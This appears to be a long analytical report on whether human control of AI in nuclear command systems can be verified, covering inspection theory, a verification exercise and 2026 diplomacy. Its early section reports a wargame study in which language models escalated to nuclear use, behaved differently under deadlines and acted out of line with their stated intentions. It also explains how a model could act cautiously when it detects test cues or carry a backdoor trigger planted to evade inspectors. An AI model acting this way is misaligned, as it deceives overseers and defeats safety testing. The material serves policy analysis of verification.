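If inspectors cannot observe how people use a program, they might still test the advice it gives. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) shows what such testing can reveal. In this experiment at King's College London, three large language models (AI systems trained mainly on text) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

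Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time on every turn. Each model first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

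At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and the simulated accidents escalated two lesser moves by GPT-5.2 to all-out war.

The most important result for an inspector is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in games with deadlines. In nine games without a deadline, it was mostly restrained and lost every match against another model. In the 12 games with one, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time it played and won six of its eight matches against other models. Its median peak on the simulation's escalation scale, which ended at 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. A tester who had used only the games without deadlines would have called it cautious. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the experiment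 cannot fully separate their effects.

Some of the aggression also came from the script, which described one of the leaders as unpredictable. In some scenarios, a player was told that its opportunity might not come again. The games had winners and losers, which may reward escalation in a way that a real crisis does not.

The experiment shows even less about real command systems. The models played leaders, while in a command post a program would more likely classify sensor tracks or suggest options to a person. The games had no radar data, military staff, launch procedures or human who could refuse, so they cannot show how often a real program would recommend nuclear use or whether a leader would follow the advice. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and writes that nobody proposes to let such models make nuclear decisions.

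AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* criticises studies of this kind as hypothetical, arguing that governments are unlikely ever to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine. That is a good reason not to read the results as a forecast, but the concern about advice remains. A model whose recommendations change sharply with a deadline could mislead a leader who keeps full authority over the launch.

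A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. A test often contains clues that it is a test, such as invented country names or an unusually tidy problem, and training can lead a model to answer more cautiously when those clues are present, even if nobody intended this. A dishonest owner could also train a model to give moderate advice unless a particular code appeared in its input. A code of eight letters and digits has about 2.8 trillion possible values, and inspectors who tried a thousand every second would need almost 90 years to try them all.

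Asking the model to explain itself would not solve the problem. In one of Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it might be underweighting the risks of escalation and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. Gemini's actions matched its public signals only about half the time. These results show that a model's stated intentions can be a poor guide to its next move, although they do not measure honesty in ordinary use because the game allowed bluffing.

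Interpretability researchers examine the calculations inside a model to avoid relying on its answers. They look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to ideas such as "threat" or "deception", then alter those patterns to see whether the output changes. This can provide good evidence that a model contains a particular pattern. But an inspector would usually need evidence that something is absent, such as a hidden rule for recommending a launch, and a search that finds nothing may have missed it.

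Two rival governments would also have to agree on what the patterns mean. Interpretability has no agreed benchmark like the one for neutron readings from Soviet missiles. One team might label a pattern "urgency" and another "preference for attack", and each could produce examples that fit its label.

The inspectors would need access to the model's internal numbers, which would let them copy it or search for inputs that fool it. They would also have to repeat the inspection after every update. Even if both governments accepted the result, they would not learn from it how a crew used the advice.

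## What inspections reveal, and how much certainty is enough

Information that would help an inspector check a limit, such as the wiring of a launch console, the parameters of a warning model or a crew's real decision times, would also help a rival plan an attack. Governments were refusing inspections for this reason long before AI was a concern. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a theory around this problem to try to predict when an agreement is possible.

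### A floor and a ceiling for access

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016. Coe and Vaynman reason that rivals could reach the same outcome by bargaining, without the expense, so the rarity of arms control needs explaining. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. If inspectors learned only whether the state complied, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the forbidden weapon, because signing would leave neither side militarily worse off. The obstacle must then be what else inspectors learn. For example, inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles can also learn how best to attack it.

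In their model, one state could secretly build a weapon and another state monitors it. In each period the attempt costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. A finished weapon would gain the cheat $G$. The most that the other state can offer as a reward for honesty is $S$, which it withdraws if it finds out. Monitoring exposes unfinished work with probability $\tau$. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future payoffs, cheating does not pay if

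$$[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S\ \ge\ \lambda G-k.$$

The left side is the cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. The loss arises because the other state learns of the weapon either when it is finished or when monitoring exposes the work.

With invented values of $S=10$, $G=50$ and $k=1$, an attempt that has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period must be exposed by monitoring at least 33 per cent of the time. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the minimum rises to 88 per cent. A short breakout time therefore steeply raises the rate at which monitoring must expose attempts.

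Monitoring has a ceiling because the more the monitoring state's inspectors learn, the better that state would do in a war. Beyond some level, it would rather attack than keep the agreement. If that level were 60 per cent in the example, any monitoring between 33 and 60 per cent would satisfy both sides for the slower weapon, but no level would for the faster one. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and their main results still hold.

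The model leaves out two things that matter a good deal for software. Its monitoring can miss violations but never raises false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman acknowledge would make a deal harder to sustain because an honest state might be punished anyway. They also assume that the monitoring state acts on what it finds, but NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiating process. If the cheat in the example expected punishment only half the time, even perfect monitoring would not deter it from building the faster weapon.

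The historical evidence is strongest for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, then concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. In the second round, American negotiators proposed inspecting only one production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both rounds involved the same states and weapons, but only the second produced a treaty. However, Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, so we cannot attribute the treaty to the new inspection plan alone.

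Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid the programmes and protected him. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

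### A silo, a patrol drone and command software

Whether any room remains between the floor and the ceiling depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how many other things armed forces and companies do with the technology, and it determines how much inspectors learn by accident. Agreements are easiest for technologies that are easy to distinguish and have few other uses. Technologies that are hard to distinguish and widely used fall into what the paper calls a "dead zone".

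Missile silos are among the easy cases for verification, but long-range missiles were once harder to verify. American and Soviet talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, when Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and launched from well-known centres. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the agreements that followed to this divergence and say better satellites had little to do with them, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites. Both probably mattered, because a silo is recognizable only to someone who can photograph it.

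Patrol drones fall in the dead zone, where inspections can miss violations and also reveal too much about a country's other capabilities. An armed drone may look like a survey drone, and inspectors at a drone factory could learn how quickly the country could build many other kinds. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour where possession is too hard to check. An exclusion zone avoids most of the difficulty because it limits where drones operate rather than which drones a country has.

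They excluded communications technology from their cases, so applying their scale to NC3 software extends it beyond the cases they studied. An inspector also has to draw a different line, because the permitted and forbidden programs are both military and differ only in their roles.

| | Telling permitted from forbidden | What else an inspection would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Easy, from a satellite | Little outside the missile force |
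| Patrol drone | Hard, unless the rule concerns only its position | Sensors, production capacity and civilian designs |
| NC3 software | Very hard, because one program can advise or launch depending on its connections | Fewer unrelated activities, but the means of ordering retaliation |

The last entry shows a weakness in using integration to predict how much harm an inspection would do. A launch console has one use, so on this scale it resembles a nuclear reactor, which West Germany could open to inspectors in the 1960s without revealing much about its army. But integration measures only how many secrets lie near the inspected object, not how valuable they are.

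### Why command systems are the extreme case

A rival that learns how the launch order reaches a missile might prevent anyone from firing it, which it couldn't do just by knowing how much the missile can carry. For example, if a state's 300 missiles all receive their orders through three control centres, an attacker who knows the connections can target the three centres instead of the 300 missiles.

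Coe and Vaynman do not discuss NC3, but their reasoning suggests that limits on software there would be hard to verify safely. A state can install forbidden software within an hour, which raises the minimum access inspectors need. Even modest access could greatly improve the monitoring state's prospects in a first strike, which lowers the maximum access the inspected state can safely allow. The information inspectors gain also stays useful for a long time. The owner can replace a launch code the same day, but moving a buried cable or a command bunker takes years.

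The inspected state would know all this, and its reaction might be worse than the original problem. An inspection meant to confirm human control could give it a motive to abandon that control. A government that suspects its rival can now cut off its orders has a reason to fire earlier in a crisis, or to let a machine fire if the orders stop. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared its orders would be cut off.

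Inspections are less dangerous for a state with several independent ways of sending the launch order, because inspectors who saw one would not learn how to block the others. The danger also depends on which part they inspect. Revealing the direction of a one-way status link is far less dangerous than revealing the route of the cable that carries the launch signal.

A state must also accept the inspections it demands of others. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators for New START, writes in her foreword to *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024) that the US Air Force and Navy would have to put up with whatever inspections American diplomats wanted in Russia. If these slowed operations too much or revealed too much about warheads, the United States would refuse them.

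### Showing inspectors less

Engineers and negotiators have tried to make more inspection possible by reducing what inspectors learn from each check. Under managed access, the host may cover sensitive equipment, ban cameras or limit the length of a visit, while the inspectors choose what to examine and record any refusal. Managed access protects code less well than equipment, because an inspector who is an experienced programmer can remember a flaw without copying the code.

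An information barrier withholds a measurement from inspectors and shows them only whether the item passed. A detector might take a full reading of a warhead, and a computer would compare it with an agreed standard and light a green or red lamp. The owner needs to know that the device does not store or transmit the reading, and the inspectors need to know that no hidden switch makes the lamp green. Both therefore want electronics simple enough to examine completely.

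The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype device for warhead inspections around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The chip has only a few thousand transistors, so specialists can check its layout under a microscope. Its original manufacturer is also very unlikely to have hidden a flaw in it to defeat such inspections decades later. For launch software, a similar device could compute the hash of the installed program and show only whether it matched the approved version's hash. It would be slow, but a checkpoint program is short and nobody needs the answer within seconds.

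Zero-knowledge methods let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for warheads in 2014. Inspectors pick a warhead from a deployed missile, which lets them assume the warhead is real. To test whether a second warhead is identical, they shine neutrons through both, with an array of detectors behind each.

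Suppose a real warhead would let 300 neutrons through to one detector. The host secretly preloads that detector with 700 counts, and preloads the others so that each total should also come to 1,000. The inspectors then decide which of two preloaded arrays of detectors goes behind which warhead. If both warheads are real, every detector ends up at about 1,000 and the inspectors learn nothing about the design. If one is fake, some totals will be wrong. A host who preloaded one array to suit the fake would have a 50 per cent chance of being caught each time, because the inspectors might put that array behind the real warhead. Researchers have since tested the idea on metal cubes.

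Pomper and colleagues apply a related mathematical method to records. In their proposed tracking system, each warhead has a digital "passport", and the parties exchange cryptographic codes instead of the underlying data. The team demonstrated this approach in December 2022. They would also use zk-SNARKs, short proofs that a computer has processed hidden data correctly, to analyse records from the trucks and other equipment that handle warheads. This might let a state show that its movement records are consistent without revealing where any warhead is.

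A similar proof could show that secret command software has a stated property, such as rejecting every unsigned launch order. Inspectors would still have to check that the console runs that software and that nothing bypasses it. The warhead comparison shows that two objects are the same, which is enough if one of them is certainly a warhead. But showing that two programs are the same is useful only if somebody trustworthy has already examined one of them.

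### The Menzingen experiment

On 8 March 2023 a team led by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) tried out some of these ideas at a former air-defence base near Menzingen, Switzerland. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes the exercise, which rehearsed an inspection under an imaginary agreement to remove nuclear weapons from storage sites near the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them. Inspectors had to confirm that no weapons were present, so the host could keep the weapons' number and design secret.

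The base covers about 600 by 400 metres and has 32 hardened bunkers. Six inspectors first walked around the base to compare it with the hosts' diagram. They found several structures that the diagram left out, including a bunker that the hosts would not open because it belonged to the launch-control system. The inspectors could only measure its door and photograph it with an instant camera with no internet connection. The door matched those of the bunkers declared capable of storing nuclear weapons.

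They then chose two bunkers to enter. The rules set a different test for each category of object inside, and some objects needed only a visual check. A wooden structure stood in for a weapons vault, and the hosts kept it covered but pushed the tarpaulin inwards to show there was no room for a warhead underneath. The teams also used methods outside the rules. An inspector partly lifted a missile box, which suggested it weighed less than 100 kilograms, and a host tapped it to show that it sounded hollow. Podvig calls visual inspection "surprisingly effective".

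Closed containers needed radiation tests. The organisers had put radioactive material in two of four containers without telling the inspectors which. For the neutron test, the inspectors measured the natural background $B$ for 150 seconds and set the alarm threshold at

$$B+4\sqrt{B}=13+4\sqrt{13}\approx 27.4,$$

which they rounded up to 28 counts. The container with a neutron source produced 4,485 counts. An empty container in the neighbouring bunker produced 45, so the inspectors recorded an anomaly and reported that they could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons.

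The extra neutrons had almost certainly leaked from the source next door. After the team removed the sources, the count in the same bunker was only 1.5. Because the inspectors could not move the container out, they had measured the background in the open air. If they had measured it inside the bunker without the container, the background would have been about 45 and the threshold about 72, and the container would have passed.

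The gamma-ray test, which looked for uranium and plutonium, gave the right result for both containers, but only just for the empty one. The empty container's reading in the plutonium range was 130 counts above the background, and 146 would have caused a false alarm. The inspectors had pointed the detector at a wall for the background measurement and at the doors for the container measurement, which probably accounts for most of the difference. The device ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and saved no measurements to disk. Not saving them protects the host's secrets if the host trusts the device, but a Raspberry Pi is far harder to examine than a 6502.

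A host could also hide a radioactive source nearby while inspectors measured the background radiation, which could raise the threshold enough for a real weapon to pass.

### From warheads to software

Much of the Menzingen procedure would work at a command post. The host could supply a diagram of the rooms and cables, the inspectors could check it on foot, and both sides could record disputes for a joint commission to settle. An inspector can look for an undeclared cable much as the Swiss team looked for an undeclared bunker. Mittelsteadt's method of tracing commands includes a similar check that something is absent.

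Inspectors can test for a nuclear weapon because it is too big to fit in a small box, weighs a good deal and contains material that a detector can find. That test does not work for a program, which has none of these properties. The advance notice that inspectors have to give also matters more, because a technician can delete a program without leaving the room. Removing a set of warheads takes guarded convoys that satellites may spot. At Menzingen, a radar satellite did pick up what may have been a vehicle moving while the site was supposed to be locked down.

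Podvig recommends that inspectors have the right to enter every building, with the host covering any secret equipment inside. That would have resolved the dispute over the launch-control bunker, because inspectors looking for a bomb don't need to see an electronics cabinet too small to hold one. But covering the cabinet would defeat the purpose of an inspection meant to find a program running in it.

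A refusal to cooperate would also be harder to interpret in this case. Podvig writes that inspections rarely catch a violation directly and that unwillingness to cooperate has been the most reliable sign of one. Iraq shows that this sign can mislead. A refusal is good evidence of a violation only if honest states seldom refuse, and almost any nuclear state would refuse to let inspectors see its launch electronics.

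### Three inspections or seven

Even if both governments accepted the same method, they would still have to agree on how much of it to use. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that the two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

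Some arithmetic shows why no expert could have settled the number of inspections. Suppose, for illustration, that the instruments recorded 100 unexplained tremors a year and that inspectors picked among them at random. If one tremor were a secret test, three inspections would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it and seven would have a 7 per cent chance. If ten were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 27 and 53 per cent. Real inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors. A government could calculate how much four more inspections would raise the chance of detection, but it would still have to judge whether a 27 per cent chance of exposure would deter Moscow and how much spying four more visits would allow.

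Nitze's test still requires this judgement, because somebody has to decide which violations are militarily significant. Nancy Gallagher's history, *The Politics of Verification* (1999), is largely about who decides and how. Daley draws on her work to describe the argument over "decoupling", in which a tester muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but how much it would help a cheat depended on the rock, how hard it was to dig the cavity unnoticed and whether gas would leak out. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheat and treated any remaining possibility as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how hard the trick would be and what would happen to a state caught trying it.

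Coe and Vaynman count Gallagher among the scholars who treat domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. They reply that these domestic fights are so hard only because the trade-off leads each state to refuse the inspections that would satisfy the other's hardliners. Their argument explains why the Soviet Union cared about four extra visits, but not why Washington settled on seven rather than five. In their model, known payoffs determine the minimum level of inspection. Real governments have to guess at those payoffs, and opponents of an agreement can always make guesses that call for more inspection. Gallagher's account therefore better explains where the minimum ends up.

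Estimates would vary even more for a rule against machine launch. Seismologists could at least estimate how large an explosion a cavity might hide. Nobody has comparable figures for how often inspectors would miss a hidden line into a launch console, so an opponent of the rule could claim almost any rate and a supporter could not disprove it.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring can intensify these disputes. Software that is better at finding violations is also better at extracting other secrets from the same data, including data that a rival has stored for years. A state that foresees this will hand over less data. That leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents use to demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard requires more access, which revives the fear of spying.

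Daley considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare any AI training run above a certain amount of computing. Records of chip use could show whether a run was too large, but combined with satellite images and hiring data they could also reveal a laboratory's schedule or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. Daley's argument is theoretical, and he does not measure this effect. Some past improvements in monitoring did help. By Coe and Vaynman's account, satellites made the missile agreements of the 1970s possible, and the factory sensor helped make the 1987 treaty acceptable. But neither required a government to hand over more data. The satellites would have been overhead even without a treaty, and the sensor appealed to both sides because it revealed so little.

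Among nuclear forces, Daley's argument is strongest for submarines. Hydrophones good enough to detect a small electric drone at the edge of a submarine sanctuary would also record the owner's submarines as they left. If the owner shared the recordings to prove that a drone had intruded, a rival could use them to learn what the owner's submarines sound like, and could extract more from the same recordings as software improved. The argument is weak for satellites in high orbit. Other countries can already track their positions, so a rule about how close they may come reveals little that those countries couldn't learn with a good telescope.

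How much an inspection of a command system reveals depends on what data leaves the building. A future program might find a way to delay or forge an order by analyzing crew decision times, exercise scores or electromagnetic recordings. A lamp that shows only whether a software hash matches the expected value reveals much less, but a rival could still infer from a sudden run of mismatches that the owner was replacing software everywhere.

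Daley wants monitoring systems to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected state can check what a system collected, kept and passed on. He also wants the two sides to agree in advance which cheating methods to test against, so that opponents cannot keep inventing new ones as a deal approaches. He cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing verification methods that later became part of the system for verifying the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI moves too fast for that timetable and suggests short rounds of testing, starting with unofficial ones.

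Governments could apply the idea to NC3 at little risk, because a test does not need a working command post. The Menzingen team learned about false alarms at a base that had no nuclear weapons. Two governments could build a mock launch console with invented codes, let one team hide a forbidden connection in it, and count how often the other team finds it. The results would give both sides a measured miss rate to discuss, but would not settle how much certainty is enough.

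## Political obstacles and the steps proposed to overcome them

No nuclear-armed state has agreed to let another check what machines do in its command system. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have not even settled who should negotiate. The United States wants China in the next arms agreement. China says the United States and Russia must first cut their much larger arsenals. Russia wants to include Britain and France, which are reluctant because their arsenals are small.

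Two rival states could adopt a rule against letting machines launch nuclear weapons before all five states agreed to it. If both kept the rule, each would be in less danger from the other's false alarms, whatever the remaining three did.

### What each government has said

All five say that people will control nuclear use, but they promise slightly different things.

| State | Public position on human control | Vote on Resolution 80/23 | Position on wider nuclear talks |
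|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions | Against | China should take part |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role | Against | Britain and France should take part |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained | The two largest powers should cut first; offers a no-first-use agreement |
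| France and Britain | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Against | Prefer the existing five-power meetings |

The American promise goes back at least to the Biden administration's 2022 review of nuclear policy, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. The promise covers decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as decisions to start. The American, French and British promises also cover the information behind a decision, which makes them broader than the sentence Biden and Xi agreed in 2024. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control, according to The Straits Times.

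Less is known about the other four nuclear-armed states. Indian officials have declined to discuss AI in their nuclear forces. Pakistan has explained its objections to the UN resolution but has not described its own practice. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it has no published policy on who or what may launch them. A North Korean law of September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether officers or machines would carry this out, so its wording fits an order given in advance to human crews as well as a device like Perimeter.

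### Resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demands that humans keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asks them to report to relevant forums on how they carry out these policies, but reporting is voluntary and "without prejudice to national security". The resolution also calls for confidence-building measures and puts the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda.

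The resolution is not legally binding. It defines neither control nor oversight, and it gives nobody a right to inspect anything.

The UN General Assembly's voting record shows 118 states in favour, 9 against and 44 abstaining. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among the nine opponents, and China, India and Pakistan among those that abstained.

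Russia objected to the resolution, calling it premature to discuss the subject in the Assembly before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. France, Britain and the United States said the text ignored the potential benefits of AI in command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out nuclear risks from AI outside command systems. It added that states differ in how they run these systems and how much they disclose about them.

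The Western complaint is accurate, since the only benefit the resolution mentions is that AI might help verify disarmament. The wording is also broad. A critic could argue that a program that discards false radar tracks, with nobody checking each one, is already outside human control. But France, Britain and the United States had promised human involvement in every action critical to informing a decision, which is nearly as broad. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. This explains the votes better than the complaints about the text do, and it fits Russia's objection, which was about who should discuss the subject first.

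### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, as Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports. It also allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. Russia refused to restart them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, so there had been no inspections for almost six years when the treaty expired.

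The data exchanges continued after the inspections stopped. A speaker on the podcast Global Insights says there were about 20,000 notifications over the treaty's history. That averages between four and five a day when spread over the 12 years before Russia's suspension.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main numerical limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Trump said the offer sounded "like a good idea to me", according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Disarmament Requires Action Not Just Words* (2026), but no deal followed. In February 2026 American and Russian negotiators agreed to start new talks quickly and to reopen contacts between their armed forces. Eight months later the Kremlin's spokesman was still urging both sides to resume dialogue.

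### Meetings in 2026

The five recognised nuclear powers hold regular consultations called the P5 process. In the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), Thomas Countryman, a former American arms control official, described these consultations as infrequent and lower-level, with almost no visible results. The Review Conference, held about every five years, failed to reach agreement in May. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, citing the Arms Control Association, reports that the five are discussing AI risks in closed consultations. This account is second-hand, and the five have announced no agreement from the talks.

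Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. In Beijing in May, Trump raised "denuclearization" and said that the response was very positive but that China made no commitments. In September they agreed to create a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents and left the details to their next meeting, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Jiang had proposed a military hotline for such incidents weeks earlier. The September agreement covered AI incidents in general, and a hotline does not limit what either side's machines may do.

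They met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements after the talks contained this agreement ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a looser version from the Chinese state news agency, which said Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Until the governments publish a common text, Bessent's account is evidence that the leaders reached an understanding, but it is a weaker basis for inspection than the single sentence of 2024.

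Putin joined them the same day for the first meeting of all three leaders. Before the meeting, Pravda.Ru reported, citing the South China Morning Post, that the three countries were seeking an agreement on human control of nuclear decisions. The leaders' declaration, published in full as Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. In it, they repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump says deal on denuclearisation ‘hard to do psychologically’*, Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the decisions.

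Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. The talks could produce a definition of human control that nuclear negotiators might borrow, but they have not yet led to limits on any weapon.

### Unequal forces and the value of ambiguity

China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry has called it unreasonable and unrealistic to expect China to join three-way disarmament talks. In Shenzhen, Xi instead called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons. Britain and France make a similar argument about the size of their arsenals.

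Unequal arsenals are a good reason to refuse equal cuts, but a poor reason to refuse a rule on machine launch, which takes away no weapons. The inequality does matter for inspections. A leak about how orders reach Britain's single patrolling missile submarine could endanger its whole deterrent, whereas the United States could survive a similar leak more easily because it also has land-based missiles and bombers. A government that expects few of its weapons to survive an attack may also be more tempted to automate retaliation.

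Some proposals avoid the problem by letting each state keep roughly what it has. In TASS's *Russian, Chinese, US leaders could agree on new nuclear arms limitation measures*, Kimball suggests a freeze on strategic launchers. By his figures, the United States and Russia have fewer than 800 each, China has about 550, and Britain and France have 96 between them. He thinks states could verify the freeze with their own intelligence. It would give the five governments something to negotiate that China has less reason to reject, though it would not restrict autonomous systems.

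Governments also keep secrets because uncertainty helps deter attackers. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France would no longer publish the size of its arsenal, according to Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026). A state that hides its warhead count is unlikely to disclose which computer programs help command those warheads.

A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might want to stay ambiguous about whether a machine could launch its missiles, so that its enemy suspects they would fire anyway. Verified human control would remove that suspicion. But the deterrent benefit depends on the enemy knowing something about the system, and the Soviet Union got little deterrence from Perimeter because it kept the system secret.

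### Military advantage and private suppliers

Each government worries that its rival will use an agreement to catch up. When the United States voted against a broader UN resolution on military AI in 2025, its delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Trump told CBS News in November 2026 that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put the country in a "deep second position". Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance and argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for new barriers.

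These fears are a stronger argument against limits on warning and planning software than against a ban on letting machines decide to launch. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can act faster than its adversaries. A military can gain that speed by using AI to sort sensor reports and still leave the launch decision to a person. Militaries would therefore give up little advantage under a ban that covered only launch decisions, but they may still oppose it if they expect negotiators to ask for further limits later.

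Private companies make some of the software that inspectors might need to examine. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026), Anduril works with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft and Lockheed Martin with Meta on military tools. This does not show that any of their products is in a nuclear command system. If one were, the government might not have the right to show the model's weights to foreign inspectors, and the supplier would worry about exposing its trade secrets. The same model might also serve thousands of commercial customers, so a weakness found during an inspection could affect all of them.

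Private ownership has not stopped verification elsewhere. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention routinely visit commercial chemical plants. A government could write inspection rights into its purchasing contracts before it needs them. It could also build its own checkpoint between a supplier's model and the launch equipment, and limit inspection to that checkpoint. Updates are harder, because a company used to changing its software every few weeks would have to ask a rival state before changing anything inside a verification zone.

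### Ratification and old disputes

Two-thirds of the senators voting must approve an American treaty, so 34 out of 100 can block it. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999. Opponents argued, among other things, that monitoring could miss small explosions. Opponents of a rule on AI could argue their case more easily, since nobody has measured how often inspectors would miss a forbidden connection.

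A president can avoid the Senate by making a political commitment, but the next president can drop it. The United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024, under Biden, and opposed a similar one in 2025, under Trump. Ratification can also be reversed. Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Negotiators would also have to deal with very different bureaucracies. China's foreign ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear weapons, while responsibility in Washington is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Freeman writes that Chinese officials will not talk to the United States about an incident until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. Such a delay would seriously weaken any procedure for settling urgent compliance questions.

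Past accusations add to the distrust. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. It has also accused China of secret nuclear testing, which China denies. American and Chinese officials discussed arms control in November 2023, but China later suspended the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan (European Council on Foreign Relations, *From declaration to feasibility*, 2026). Better technology might have helped with the first two disputes, but not with the third, which wasn't about nuclear weapons.

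### Are unverified pledges worth making?

Kimball wants the five powers to consider a binding declaration on human control, followed by technical talks. They could make the declaration before any inspections are in place. Its main effect would probably be inside each government. An officer asked to approve an automatic launch mode could point to the president's promise, and a legislator could ask how the military was carrying it out. Other states could also hold a government to its public promise.

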